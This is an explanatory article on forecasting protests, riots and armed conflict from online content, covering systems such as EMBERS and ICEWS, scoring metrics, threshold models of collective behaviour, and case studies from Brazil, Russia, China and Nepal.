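# Early warning of protest, unrest and armed conflict from online content

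## What it means to give early warning from online content

Early warning of unrest and armed conflict means telling somebody that a protest, riot or war is likely, soon enough for the warning to be useful. Governments and scholars have tried to do this with statistics since the 1970s. Since about 2010, some of them have turned to online content: social media posts, search queries, event pages for marches, Wikipedia edits and online news. They use it mostly because it is fast and detailed. Statistical offices publish income or population figures once a year for a whole country, whereas a call to march on Saturday can be read as soon as somebody posts it, and it often names a street.

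People who want to protest together have to tell one another when and where to meet, and they now do much of this publicly online. This is the basic argument for using online content for early warning, and it is a good one for marches. It is weaker for riots that nobody planned, and weaker still for attacks by an army that keeps its plans secret.

### What an alert contains

Researchers ask for an *alert*, a dated statement that a certain kind of event will happen at a certain place and time, usually with a probability. People can learn little from a vaguer warning, such as "there may be trouble in Ecuador this winter", because it can hardly turn out wrong.

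A team led by Virginia Tech built the forecasting system EMBERS for IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. From November 2012, EMBERS issued daily, city-level forecasts of civil unrest in ten Latin American countries, producing thousands in all. Every month, MITRE, an outside organisation, scored the forecasts against a list of protests that its analysts compiled from newspapers.

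Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, in *'Beating the News' with EMBERS* (2014), reproduce one alert in full. EMBERS sent it on 27 December 2013, and it had five parts:

- When: 4 January 2014
- Where: Quito, in the province of Pichincha, Ecuador
- Who: an ethnic group
- Why: energy and resources
- Probability: 0.87

MITRE's list contains a matching protest in Quito on 2 January, with the same kind of participants and the same grievance. The forecast date was two days off. The alert came six days before the protest and nine days before a newspaper reported it on 5 January, and either figure could be taken as the lead time.

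The entries for "who" and "why" come from fixed lists. Reasons fall into seven broad classes, such as housing or employment and wages, and each alert also specifies whether the protest will turn violent. These fixed categories let a scorer compare an alert with an event field by field without arguing over what the forecaster meant. A single protest in Quito can't confirm or refute an alert's probability, which has to be checked across many alerts. If the system's probabilities are accurate, about 87 of every 100 alerts marked 0.87 should come true.

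### Forecasting, detection, coding and risk estimation

People use "prediction" for at least four different tasks, which the Quito protest helps to distinguish. The alert of 27 December was a *forecast* because it came before the protest.

*Detection* means identifying an event once it has begun. A program that picks up a burst of posts about crowds in central Quito on the morning of 2 January has detected the protest. That may be quicker than the press and quite valuable to an embassy, but it leaves no time to prepare. Detection is easily confused with early warning. IARPA's *Open Source Indicators*, the official summary of the programme that paid for EMBERS, describes methods to "anticipate and/or detect" events and so "beat the news", which a system can do by reporting an event after it starts but before the press does. Ramakrishnan and colleagues surveyed earlier work on extracting events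 from text and judged all but one of the studies to be mainly about detection.

*Coding* turns reports of past events into rows of data. A coder reads a newspaper report and records the event's date, place, participants and type. ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data), an organisation that tracks political violence and demonstrations in every country, employs trained researchers to do this. They work from sources in more than 75 languages, and ACLED publishes new data every week. Other projects use software to read the reports. A coded dataset contains no forecasts, but forecasters need one to train a model and then to score it against recorded events, so coding errors can distort both steps.

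*Long-run risk estimation* identifies fragile places but does not predict the day unrest will begin. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Goldstone, Bates and colleagues estimated which countries would fall into civil war, regime collapse or mass killing two years later. A current example is the ACLED Conflict Watchlist for 2026, which highlights ten crisis areas for the year ahead. A police commander cannot plan a Saturday shift from such a list, and a foreign ministry cannot judge whether Ecuador's government will last from an alert for a march in Quito.

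Large systems combine these jobs. Lockheed Martin's *Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS)* describes a single product that can "monitor, assess, and forecast" crises. An accuracy figure for such a system means little unless the reader knows which job it measures.

### Protests, riots and armed conflicts

ACLED's codebook distinguishes protests from riots by how the participants behave. A demonstration is an in-person public gathering of three or more people for a shared cause. It is a *protest* if the participants do not use violence, even when the police use violence against them, and a *riot* if they fight, throw rocks or destroy property. The riot category also includes mobs that attack people outside any demonstration. A strike counts only if a demonstration accompanies it.

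Ramakrishnan and colleagues used the wider term *civil unrest* for people protesting against a government or other large organisation over specific policies or issues. They included strikes but excluded crime for private gain. A forecast of a refinery strike with no rally could therefore count as correct under their definition and as a false alarm under a narrower one.

*Mobilisation* is the recruiting, persuading and organising that bring people onto the street or into an armed group. It happens before the event and has no single date. Most online *signals*, meaning measurable features such as a call to march or a rise in searches, are traces of mobilisation, so the forecaster has to infer the event from them.

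The usual definition of armed conflict comes from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP). It requires a dispute over government or territory in which armed force between two parties, at least one of them a state, results in "at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year". UCDP calls a conflict with at least 1,000 such deaths in a year a war. *Violent Political Protest* (Svensson, Schaftenaar and Allansson, 2022) added a category between riot and armed conflict, in which informally organised civilians challenge a state and at least 25 casualties result within a year.

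*Escalation* is a rise in the intensity of fighting already under way, for instance across the 1,000-death threshold. *Onset* is the start of a conflict, which can be coded in several ways. *UCDP Onset Dataset Codebook* (Öberg, Dale and Yilmaz, 2024) gives three options for civil conflicts and three for conflicts between states. Under one option, a country already fighting one rebel group can have a second onset when another group takes up arms. Another option excludes such cases because the coders treat a country at war as no longer at risk of a new conflict. Fighting that resumes after a quiet spell may also count as a new onset, and the user can set the required length of that spell from one to twenty years. Two teams forecasting "civil conflict onset" for the same countries and years can therefore be predicting different events.

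Protests and riots are far more common than armed conflicts. *Raleigh Report* (Raleigh, 2025) gives ACLED's count for the year to mid-November 2025 as 155,566 protests and 18,378 riots, or roughly 425 protests and 50 riots a day. UCDP recorded 65 armed conflicts involving states in 2025, a record, and 13 of them were wars, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* press release of June 2026. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) places those 65 conflicts in 35 countries. New conflicts are rarer still, since most conflicts active in a given year began earlier. Goldstone and colleagues found 141 onsets of instability in about 7,500 country-years (one country observed for one year) between 1955 and 2003, a rate of 1.9 per cent, or about three onsets a year worldwide.

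Protests outnumber armed conflicts partly because of how each is counted. Three people with a placard count as a protest, while a conflict needs 25 deaths, and a war with thousands of separate battles is still one conflict. But protests are also more common in reality, because organisers can easily call a march and do it again the next week, while a rebellion needs weapons, money and people prepared to die.

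Protests are far more common than wars, so they would be useful warning signs if they often led to war. Raleigh (2026), who heads ACLED, reviewed more than a million protests and riots over about six years and argued in *Raleigh Report* that they are generally not precursors of larger conflicts, because the participants are very unlikely recruits. There are exceptions, but a system's good record in forecasting protests is little reason to trust its forecasts of civil war.

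### How to score a forecast

Suppose a model examines 1,000 country-years, of which 20 lead to the onset of a conflict. This is a *base rate* of 2 per cent, close to the one Goldstone and colleagues found. Suppose also that the model is right about 80 per cent of the onsets and 80 per cent of the quiet cases. These invented figures give four kinds of outcome:

| | Onset follows | No onset follows |
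|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 hits | 196 false alarms |
| No alert | 4 missed events | 784 correct silences |

*Recall* is the share of events that had an alert, here 16 of 20, or 80 per cent. *Precision* is the share of alerts that an event followed, here 16 of 212, or about 7.5 per cent. Someone who acted on every alert would be wrong more than nine times in ten, although the model is "80 per cent accurate". A model that never issued an alert would be 98 per cent accurate, even though it would miss all 20 events.

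The low precision comes from the base rate. If protests took place on half of 1,000 city-days, the same model, with no change in skill, would produce 400 hits and 100 false alarms, a precision of 80 per cent. Comparisons of precision figures for protests in busy capitals and for civil wars should always include their base rates.

Most models produce a probability, and the user picks a *threshold* above which it becomes an alert. A lower threshold catches more events at the price of more false alarms. Two common measures avoid choosing one. The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the forecast probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

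$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. The Quito alert, at 0.87, contributes about 0.02 if it matches an event and about 0.76 if it does not. Ramakrishnan and colleagues subtract the squared gap from 1, so higher is better in their results. When events are rare, a forecast can score well without being informative. Somebody who assigns 2 per cent to every country-year in the example scores 0.0196, very near the perfect score of zero, without knowing anything about particular countries.

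*AUC* measures how well a model ranks cases. It is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case in which the event happened than to one in which it did not. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1. Because only the ranking matters, a model could halve all of its probabilities and keep the same AUC. A model with a high AUC can still have very low precision if the event is rare enough.

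These numbers are hard to interpret without a *baseline*, a simple forecast that the method has to beat. The EMBERS team used a baseline that generated alerts at the average rate of events over the previous three months. If pensioners march in the same square every Wednesday, that baseline does well without using any online content, so a system that analyses millions of posts is worth running only if it does better.

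### From expert judgement to Open Source Indicators

Goldstone, in *Using Quantitative and Qualitative Models to Forecast Instability*, recounts that policymakers relied on regional experts for most of the period after 1945 to judge which countries were in danger, and that governments turned towards models because the experts failed to foresee major events. Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2012), in *Stepping into the Future*, trace statistical forecasting in international relations to the 1970s. Much of it began as policy research for the US government during the Vietnam War, and one early advocate, Stephen Andriole, was a research director at ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency (now DARPA).

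The CIA later funded the Political Instability Task Force, which produced the model by Goldstone and colleagues. The model used only four variables, of which regime type was the most powerful, and it separated unstable from stable cases two years ahead with over 80 per cent accuracy. In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found that it performed relatively poorly in more recent years, and that the Arab uprisings alone did not explain the decline. They concluded that the causes of instability change over time, which makes it harder to predict instability with models trained on past data.

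ICEWS, which DARPA started in 2007, added news reports to the data used for forecasting. Software coded events from the stories of more than 200 news sources, and the modellers combined them with slower data on politics, trade and elections. By 2012 the system produced monthly forecasts of rebellion, insurgency, ethnic violence, and domestic and international crises, up to three months ahead, for 29 countries in Asia, the Pacific and the Indian Ocean. *Wired* magazine criticised it in 2011 for missing the Arab Spring. This was rather unfair, since it covered only Asia at the time, as the political forecasting blog Predictive Heuristics pointed out. ICEWS has now largely ended too. According to Schrodt, a political scientist who developed event-coding software, its public event data end in March 2023, and the Task Force has since developed another dataset, POLECAT.

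All of this work was at the level of whole countries and of months or years. A different line of work began in August 2011, when ODNI's *IARPA Announces New Research Program* called for proposals to anticipate events from public data. The resulting programme, Open Source Indicators, ran from April 2012 to April 2015. IARPA's *Open Source Indicators (OSI)* lists among its sources social media, web searches, Wikipedia edits, satellite images and online reservation systems. EMBERS used the last of these to track cancelled restaurant bookings. The three prime contractors were HRL Laboratories, Raytheon BBN and Virginia Tech. Virginia Tech reports that EMBERS won the programme's forecasting tournament in March 2014, that the university's contract was worth over $22 million, and that the project ended in July 2016.

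EMBERS emailed each alert to IARPA and MITRE as soon as it was ready, and the date of the email became the forecast date. This arrangement mattered as much as the data, because it meant nobody could quietly adjust a forecast afterwards. A study that "predicts" the Arab Spring from archived tweets lacks this protection, since the researchers already know what happened.

### Who uses warnings

Governments paid for most of this work and remain its main customers. The US Pacific and Southern Commands tested ICEWS in 2010 and 2011, and GovEvents' *Tracking 2026 Global Conflict* advertises a briefing at which ACLED presents early-warning tools for defence, intelligence and security agencies. Regional bodies such as the African Union have also set up warning centres. Among aid organisations, Save the Children and the United Nations use ACLED's data.

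Companies and their insurers watch unrest because it costs them money. Verisk Maplecroft's *Escalating unrest, polarisation, economic woes set stage for disruptive 2026* projected insured losses of more than $50 million from the August 2025 riots in Indonesia, though the firm sells risk ratings and stands to gain if unrest seems urgent.

Researchers and practitioners now meet regularly to discuss these tools. The Center on International Cooperation's *Turning Warnings into Action, and Action into Peace*, published in September 2026, reports on a conference held in Stockholm that June. At the conference, 150 people attended in person and more than 1,500 registered for the online day. Finland's foreign ministry was among the funders. Much of the discussion was about whom early-warning systems serve.

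Ramakrishnan and colleagues expected protest forecasts to help governments plan police deployments and limit violence by small groups in large crowds. They also hoped that officials would address grievances before a march took place, and they counted a cancelled protest or a smaller turnout as a benefit to society. The march's organisers might disagree, and an alert that gives a date, a place and a population group would be just as useful to a government that wanted to arrest them.

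## Why some mobilisations can be foreseen and others cannot

A forecaster who works from online content has to infer what a crowd will do from what people write. Social scientists studied this problem long before social media existed, and many of their findings suggest that such inference is difficult. Crowds that look alike can behave in opposite ways, and people who hate a government often keep quiet about it until others speak up.

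### Two nearly identical crowds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each person in a crowd a joining threshold, which is the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins in. This is different from the probability threshold at which a forecaster issues an alert. Joining gets safer as a riot grows, because the police are less likely to arrest any one rioter. People with a threshold of 0, whom Granovetter called instigators, will riot even if nobody else is rioting.

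Suppose 100 people are standing in a square and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The instigator, who has threshold 0, breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, which makes two, enough for the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the instigator would still break a window, but nobody would join, and the riot would end with one person.

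The average thresholds of the two crowds are 49.50 and 49.51. Neither a survey nor a program that scored their posts for anger would detect a difference between the crowds.

The general rule is short. Let $F(x)$ be the share of the crowd with a threshold of $x$ or less, and $r(t)$ the share already rioting at step $t$. Then

$$r(t+1)=F[r(t)]$$

and the riot stops growing where $F(r)=r$. The outcome depends on the exact shape of $F$, especially at the low end, where the first few people decide. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When he increased the spread, the final number of rioters crept up to about six. At a standard deviation of about 12.2 it jumped to nearly 100.

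Chance makes riots even harder to foresee. If a city's inhabitants have evenly spread thresholds and 100 of them gather at random, about 37 per cent of such crowds will contain no instigator, and another 14 per cent will have one whom nobody follows. So about half of the crowds will have at most one rioter, even though they all come from the same city.

Totals, however, are easier to forecast than single cases. In another of Granovetter's examples, each incident has a 10 per cent chance of growing into a large riot. A town with one incident will probably avoid a large riot, while a city with ten has only a 35 per cent chance of avoiding one. A forecaster can therefore rank places by risk without knowing which incident will set off a riot.

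In Granovetter's model, people also always join exactly at their threshold, which is unrealistic. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let people make mistakes about 3 per cent of the time on average and allowed rioters to go home. They simulated 100 crowds of 100 people at Granovetter's critical point. With exact thresholds, almost everyone rioted in a quarter of the crowds, and the riot died out in the rest. With occasional mistakes, every crowd reached full participation within 25 steps, because someone eventually joined early wherever a gap between thresholds would have stopped the riot from spreading.

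This makes large crowds that badly want to act easier to predict, but groups of ten remained hard to predict. The same mistakes also meant that crowds with too few instigators sometimes mobilised, when under exact thresholds they would reliably have stayed quiet. These results come from simulations, and their steps can't be converted into days.

### Opinions that people hide

Kuran (1989) argued in *Sparks and prairie fires* that people who dislike their government tend to conceal it while the opposition looks weak, which is one reason forecasters cannot simply measure the thresholds. He called this *preference falsification* and built it into a model in which everyone publicly backs either the government or the opposition.

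Let $x$ be a person's private view, from 0 (entirely for the government) to 1 (entirely for the opposition), and let $S$ be the share of public support that the person expects the opposition to have. The two choices are worth

$$\text{government: } f(1-S)+N(1-x) \qquad \text{opposition: } F(S)+N(x)$$

Here $f$ and $F$ (a different $F$ from Granovetter's) are the social rewards of standing with each side, which rise with the size of that side. $N$ is the value of being honest, which is greatest when a person's public position matches their private one. A person joins the opposition once doing so is worth more to them than supporting the regime. People who hate the regime need only a small $S$ to switch, while its admirers need a large one. Everyone has a threshold for joining, but it depends on $x$, which people are hiding, so a regime can look secure when a minor event would be enough to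 bring it down.

Iran was Kuran's main example. A CIA study in September 1977, sixteen months before the monarchy ended, found the Shah's position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. As late as that December, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take Khomeini when his French visa ran out. The CIA and Khomeini's circle had excellent information and strong reasons to predict correctly.

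The revolution looked inevitable in hindsight because, once people stopped hiding their views, historians had plenty of grievances to cite. This can mislead anyone who builds a forecasting model from past revolutions, since the "warning signs" may have become clear only afterwards. *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (Kuran, 1995) concludes from this argument that such surprises will keep happening.

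When people hide their opinions, a demonstration can reveal them. *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (Lohmann, 1994) applies this idea to 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991. In an *informational cascade*, as Lohmann describes it, people learn from the turnout at one protest and act on that information at the next. East Germans had seen no mass demonstrations since the state crushed a revolt in 1953, so a large crowd was new evidence to people at home that many others shared their opinion of the regime. Once this was common knowledge, further marches revealed little, and the demonstrations slowly died out.

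Crowds gathered on thirteen consecutive Mondays from 25 September 1989, and turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, days before the Berlin Wall fell. By October anyone could have forecast the day of the next march, but it was hard to forecast its size, which was what threatened the government.

Even a complete list of private opinions might not be enough to forecast a revolt, because a forecaster would also have to know what people expect of one another. *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann, 1997) gives an example with ten people, in which a revolt succeeds if at least three take part. Each person knows only their own cost of taking part, and joins if that cost is below the expected benefit. The same preferences allow three stable sets of expectations, in which each person joins with a probability of 0, about 4 per cent or about 28 per cent. The revolt's chance of success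 is zero, about half of one per cent or about 57 per cent, respectively.

Opp, a sociologist who had surveyed Leipzig's protesters in 1990, replied that Lohmann's model was unrealistic and that the surveys were better evidence of what people had thought. He argued that the protesters had overestimated their chances. Lohmann's objection to the surveys is strong, though, because people answered them after they had won and might have remembered their expectations differently if they had lost.

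### Has the internet ended the hiding?

Kuran wrote before social media, which may now reveal in advance opinions that once came out only in a revolution. According to the review *Protests* (Cantoni, Kao and colleagues, 2023), technology can help protesters in three main ways: by informing them about other people's attitudes, by informing them about the regime, and by helping with logistics.

Evidence from China gives this view some support, which is surprising given the country's censorship. In *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017) examined 13.2 billion posts published from 2009 to 2013 on Sina Weibo, the country's leading microblogging site. They found millions that discussed protests, and these posts helped to predict protests. A government that leaves such posts up can also use them for early warning.

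*Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) reports the opposite pattern in Russia, where demonstrations followed fraud in the parliamentary elections of December 2011. Cities where more people used VK, the dominant Russian social network, had more protest. But in a survey a few weeks earlier, people in those cities had been less likely to say they were ready to demonstrate, and support for the governing party was higher there. Public posts on VK were, on average, not negative about the regime. A forecaster who ranked cities by expressed anger or readiness to march would have tended to rank them in the wrong order.

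Some of those respondents may have been hiding their views, or may have changed their minds after the fraud. Either way, their earlier statements were a poor guide. Enikolopov and colleagues, discussing an earlier study, mention that people who expect a big turnout may decide they can safely stay at home, so visible enthusiasm could reduce attendance.

Online speech reveals much that people would once have said only in private, but people who fear the police still choose their words carefully, and censors remove some of what they write. Posts that organise a protest are usually better evidence that one will happen than posts that express a mood, because organisers have to make their plans clear for people to attend.

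### Four classes of event

The EMBERS team drew a practical conclusion from years of running its forecasting system in Latin America. Muthiah, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *EMBERS at 4 years*, sorted unrest by whether its cause and its timing are known beforehand:

| | Cause known | Cause unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Timing known** | Planned events | Recurring events |
| **Timing unknown** | Spontaneous events | Black swans |

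*Planned events* are marches and strikes that parties, unions or student groups announce. The team considered most of the largest and most significant protests to be of this kind. A program can extract the date from the announcement.

*Recurring events* happen on a regular schedule, so a forecaster can predict them from the calendar alone. The team's example was the mothers in Argentina and Chile who protest every week, in the same square, over children whom the military dictatorships made disappear. The label "cause unknown" fits these protests badly, because their cause is well known.

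*Spontaneous events* follow a trigger, such as a video of police brutality or a sudden change of policy, in a place where people are already angry. A forecaster may know about the anger but be unable to predict which incident will set off a protest. Cantoni and colleagues found that possible sources of grievance (income, growth, youth unemployment and inequality) only weakly predicted whether a country would have protests in a given year, and even more weakly in autocracies and weak democracies.

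*Black swans* are rare, unforeseen events. Muthiah and colleagues gave the rise of Islamic State as an example. They doubted that anyone could forecast the beginning of such a movement, but thought models should be able to track its momentum.

The table is useful, but it is easier to fill in after the event, because whether a cause was "known" is the sort of judgement Kuran warned about. The table also leaves out size, so the Leipzig marches would fall in the same category, planned or recurring events, as a weekly gathering of pensioners.

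### Brazil, June 2013

In June 2013 Brazilian authorities raised public transport fares from 3 reais to 3.20. Protests against the increase grew into the largest in the country's recent history, with millions marching against corruption, police brutality and government overspending. Muthiah and colleagues treated the protests as a classic spontaneous event, and EMBERS missed their beginning.

EMBERS did much better after that. It forecast that the number of protests would rise about tenfold, that they would spread to other cities, and that the general population would take part. It issued an alert on 26 June, the day before about 5,000 protesters clashed with police near the stadium in Fortaleza during a Confederations Cup semi-final.

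About 68 per cent of its alerts in this period came from the component that looks for announcements of planned protests, which explains the difference between the onset and the growth. Once the first marches had drawn a crowd, organisers used Twitter, Facebook and the press to call more marches, so a wave that began spontaneously became a series of planned events.

Some time can also pass between a trigger and the main protests. In late September 2014, police in Mexico attacked a group of students, and 43 of them disappeared. The first large nationwide protests took place between 5 and 8 October, and EMBERS forecast the rise about three days ahead. EMBERS could not have predicted the attack, but people needed time to organise their response and did some of that organising in public.

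Later research suggests that the Brazilian pattern is common. Cantoni and colleagues studied 1.2 million protests between 1980 and 2020, using a database that software had compiled from news reports. Smaller protests usually came weeks before a movement's peak, but the rise to the peak was rapid. A week after the peak, the share of cities with protests had fallen by 40 per cent on average. Forecasters will therefore often see that a movement exists but have little time to see that it is about to become very large.

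### Nepal, September 2025

The date of Nepal's uprising was announced in advance, but there was almost no warning that the protests would bring down the government. On 4 September 2025 the government ordered 26 online platforms blocked, including Facebook, YouTube, WhatsApp and X, because they had not registered under new rules. TikTok had registered and remained available. Young Nepalis had already been sharing posts that contrasted the luxuries of politicians' children with the lives of everyone else, and they now circulated calls to protest in Kathmandu on 8 September.

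Police fired on the crowds that day, and 19 people died. The government lifted the ban that night. On 9 September protesters set fire to the parliament building, and the prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned.

The grievance, likely participants, city and date of the 8 September protest in Kathmandu were all visible beforehand. By the EMBERS table it was a planned event, and an alert for a youth protest against corruption there on that date would have been correct. But the alert would not have covered the most important events, which were the killings that day and the much larger revolt they triggered. The killings left less than a day to warn of the revolt.

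It is unclear whether any forecasting system issued a dated alert for either day. To show that the fall of the government was predictable, one would need a forecast from before 8 September that predicted more than a march. General remarks about angry young people and corrupt politicians would not be enough, because they would have been true of Nepal for years and of many countries where the government is still in office.

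The ban also made forecasting harder because it closed many of the places where a forecaster would have looked, or drove them behind privacy tools. A fall in posts could then have meant that people had lost interest, or only that they could no longer reach the platforms.

### Predicting protest and causing it

Nepal's government presumably did not expect a social media ban to bring more people onto the streets. Whether platforms cause protest is a separate question from whether their content predicts it. An online call to march can be a very good predictor even if the organisers would otherwise have used leaflets. A platform can also make protest more likely while its posts give no useful warning, which seems to be close to what happened in Russia in 2011.

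Simply comparing cities with many and few social media users cannot establish a cause, because cities that take up social media early may be younger, richer or more political. Enikolopov and colleagues used the history of VK to address this problem. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006 after graduating from Saint Petersburg State University, and at first approved each account himself. Most early users were students at the university. Their friends and relatives at home joined next, so cities that happened to have sent more students there while Durov was studying had more VK users in 2011.

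"Social Media and Protest Participation: Evidence From Russia" compared 625 cities, using the number of students each city had in Durov's five-year university cohort to isolate the part of VK's spread that was close to accidental. It controlled for the number who had studied at the university several years earlier or later, which should capture any general tie between a city and the university. It estimated that 10 per cent more VK users raised the probability of a protest on the first weekend after the election by 4.6 percentage points, and the number of protesters by 19 per cent.

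Several checks support a causal reading. VK use in 2011 did not predict where people had protested in 1987–1992, 1997–2002 or 2005, before the network existed. The effect was larger in bigger cities and appeared only above a certain level of use. Cities whose users were split between VK and Facebook had fewer protests, although this was statistically clear only in the larger ones. Such a split would matter if people needed to be on the same network to coordinate, but it should have mattered little if information were the main cause, because news of the fraud was widespread on both networks. In 2023 the journal published an *Online Corrigendum to "Social Media and Protest Participation"*, which cites methods for cases where an accidental source of variation is only weakly related to the thing it stands in for, so the percentages are best treated as rough.

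The Russian result helps forecast where protests will happen much more than when. VK use changed slowly and was as high in the quiet week before the election as in the week after it. When the fraud gave people a reason to protest, 133 of the 625 cities had at least one demonstration on the same weekend. The number of VK users in each city could have helped to rank the cities by risk of protest, but forecasters would still have had to foresee the trigger.

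*Social Media and Collective Action in China* (Qin, Strömberg and Wu, 2024) provides evidence on timing from protests and strikes in China between 2009 and 2017. The study uses posts and reposts to measure how strongly social media connected each pair of cities, and uses the rapid growth of these connections to separate their effect from that of other similarities between the cities. If an event in one city is followed by more events in another as their online connection strengthens, and similarities such as having the same kinds of factories don't explain the increase, the protests or strikes are probably spreading through that connection.

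*Social Media and Collective Action in China* found that social media had a sizeable effect on the spread of protests and strikes despite strict censorship. It also found that social media carried protest from one cause to another, for example from corruption to the environment, and greatly raised the probability of waves that reached many cities at once. An earlier version, *Social Media and Protests in China* (Qin, Strömberg and Wu, 2021), described the effect as rapid, short-lived and strongest between similar events. It gave tacit coordination as the likely explanation, meaning that people acted because they saw others act, without anyone arranging a joint date.

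A strike in one Chinese city was therefore a real but brief warning for cities with close online ties to it. As in Brazil, the first event signalled later ones. But this kind of signal cannot be used to forecast the first event, and if the effect fades within days, forecasters have only those days to act on it.

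## Announcements of planned protests

The simplest way to forecast a protest is to read the organisers' announcement. In *Capturing Planned Protests from Open Source Indicators*, Muthiah, Huang and colleagues (2016) searched for earlier notice of 288 protests sampled from the EMBERS project and found it for 225, or 78 per cent. They classed 49 of the rest as spontaneous and could not classify the other 14. The share announced in advance may be lower among small protests, which need less publicity and which newspapers often ignore.

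*From Seasonality to Semantics* (Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti, 2026) describes a study by Weber and colleagues of Egyptian tweets during the Arab Spring. The study tested several possible warning signs, including the overall volume of political tweets, but only a rise in tweets that explicitly mentioned future protests had significant support.

### From a news article to an alert

The planned-protest model in EMBERS looked for announcements such as one in a Venezuelan news article. Most of the article is about the National Guard using tear gas on students in Caracas the previous day, but it also mentions that the students have announced a march for Sunday.

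The program first searched for phrases from a list. Each entry specified two or more words, their language and the maximum number of words allowed between them. The entry for "plan" and "protest", with a limit of four, matched "The students are planning a couple big protests tomorrow", where three words separate the two. The program also recognized inflected forms, so "plan to strike" could match "planning to strike". The team found these combinations more accurate than single keywords.

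The sentence with the phrase also had to contain a future date. The date helps distinguish planned protests from past ones, which journalists describe in much the same words. In the Caracas article, this requirement rules out the account of the tear gas but not the students' announcement.

Next, the program converted each date expression into a calendar date, using the day of publication. In an example from Ramakrishnan and colleagues, a tweet said a union would meet "mañana" (tomorrow), which the program converted to 15 January 2013. In a tweet of 10 June 2014 about a future meeting, "Friday" became 13 June. The software got just over 80 per cent of date expressions right.

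Finding the city was harder. The Caracas article also mentions El Rosal, Baruta, Chacao and a motorway, and some of these names belong to several places. EMBERS used *probabilistic soft logic*, a method in which a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. Muthiah and colleagues explain it with an article that contains the word "Washington". The program is certain that the word is a place name (1.0) and fairly confident that it refers to Washington, D.C. (0.6). A rule states that if both are true, the article is about Washington, D.C. The combined condition has the value

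$$\max\{0,\;1.0+0.6-1\}=0.6$$

If the program's estimate that the article is about the capital is only 0.1, the rule falls short by 0.5. If the estimate is 0.7, the rule is satisfied and the shortfall is zero. With many rules in play, the program looks for the set of estimates that makes the weighted total of the shortfalls as small as possible:

$$\sum_r \lambda_r\,\bigl(\max\{0,\;\text{condition}_r-\text{conclusion}_r\}\bigr)^p$$

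Here $\lambda_r$ is the weight of rule $r$, and $p$ is 1 or 2. Place names had full weight, and names of people and organisations that contained a place, such as "mayor of Buenos Aires", had half. The rules favoured larger places, so "Los Angeles" was taken to mean the Californian city unless other evidence pointed to Los Ángeles in Chile. They also favoured answers in which the city lay in the chosen state and country. For the students' march, Caracas scored 0.42, Baruta and Chacao 0.26 each, a town called Venezuela in Cuba 0.05 and El Rosal in Colombia 0.001. The program correctly chose Caracas.

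A *naive Bayes classifier* then assigned the alert a group and a cause. For each, it chose the category that would make the words in the message most likely, treating each word as independent of the others. EMBERS compared the result with its earlier alerts. It dropped exact duplicates, updated the old alert if the only difference was a date change of two days or less, and sent anything new by email.

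For tweets, EMBERS also required at least 20 retweets, to avoid raising an alert over one person's wish for a march. Only about 5 per cent of tweets carried coordinates, so the program usually had to take the location from Twitter's place field, the user's profile or the text. Instead of counting retweets, another method, whose abstract appears in infoDOCKET's *using publicly visible social media to build detailed forecasts of civil unrest* (2015), used a classifier trained to recognise organisations likely to announce unrest. It estimated where users lived from their friends' locations, with a median error of 6.65 kilometres.

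Facebook event pages were the easiest source. EMBERS searched for public pages containing "protest" or a synonym, and on most of them the organisers had already given the date, the place (sometimes down to the street) and the sort of people involved.

### Building the phrase list

The team translated four nouns (demonstration, march, protest and strike) into Spanish and Portuguese and paired them with verbs that indicate future plans, such as "organise", "prepare" and "announce". For Twitter, they added shorter, more direct calls, such as "vamos protestar" (let's protest).

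The team then used a grammar parser to find phrases that nobody had thought of. The parser reduced "Argentines hold protests against government", for example, to the pattern of any verb with "protests" as its object. The team applied such patterns to sentences that contained one of the core nouns and a future date, and collected the words that filled the gap in the pattern. The average distance between the two words in a new phrase became the maximum allowed for that phrase. A specialist checked the results, which came to 112 phrases for news and blogs and 156 for tweets.

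A list like this needs little upkeep, which the team estimated at a quarter of one engineer's time a year, and it is easy to inspect because an analyst can see exactly which sentence caused an alert. But the program could only find calls to protest that were worded roughly like earlier ones, so somebody had to keep adding phrases.

### What the model caught

Muthiah and colleagues published results by source for March 2014, covering ten Latin American countries:

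| Source | Precision | Recall | Average lead time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News and blogs | 0.69 | 0.35 | 4.57 |
| Twitter | 0.97 | 0.15 | 2.82 |
| Facebook | 0.74 | 0.03 | 2.44 |
| Combined | 0.73 | 0.51 | 4.08 |

An alert could match a protest up to 300 kilometres away, and lead time was measured up to the newspaper report of the protest, so the figures somewhat overstate performance. Even so, reading announcements was enough to anticipate about half of the recorded protests. The recall figures for the three sources add up to 0.53, barely more than the combined figure, so the sources mostly detected different protests. Twitter alerts were very precise, probably in part because of the retweet rule, but they missed most protests.

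Newspapers and blogs were the best single source, a surprising result for a system known for its use of social media. Unions and parties evidently still told the press about their planned protests. In their later review of EMBERS as a whole, Muthiah and colleagues report that using only social media cut lead time by 55 per cent, and using only traditional media cut recall by 33 per cent.

The model caught 80 per cent of protests in Argentina and Chile, but only 27 per cent in Mexico and 3 per cent in El Salvador. The team blamed small social media audiences for the weak results in El Salvador and Ecuador, but this can hardly explain the low figure for Mexico.

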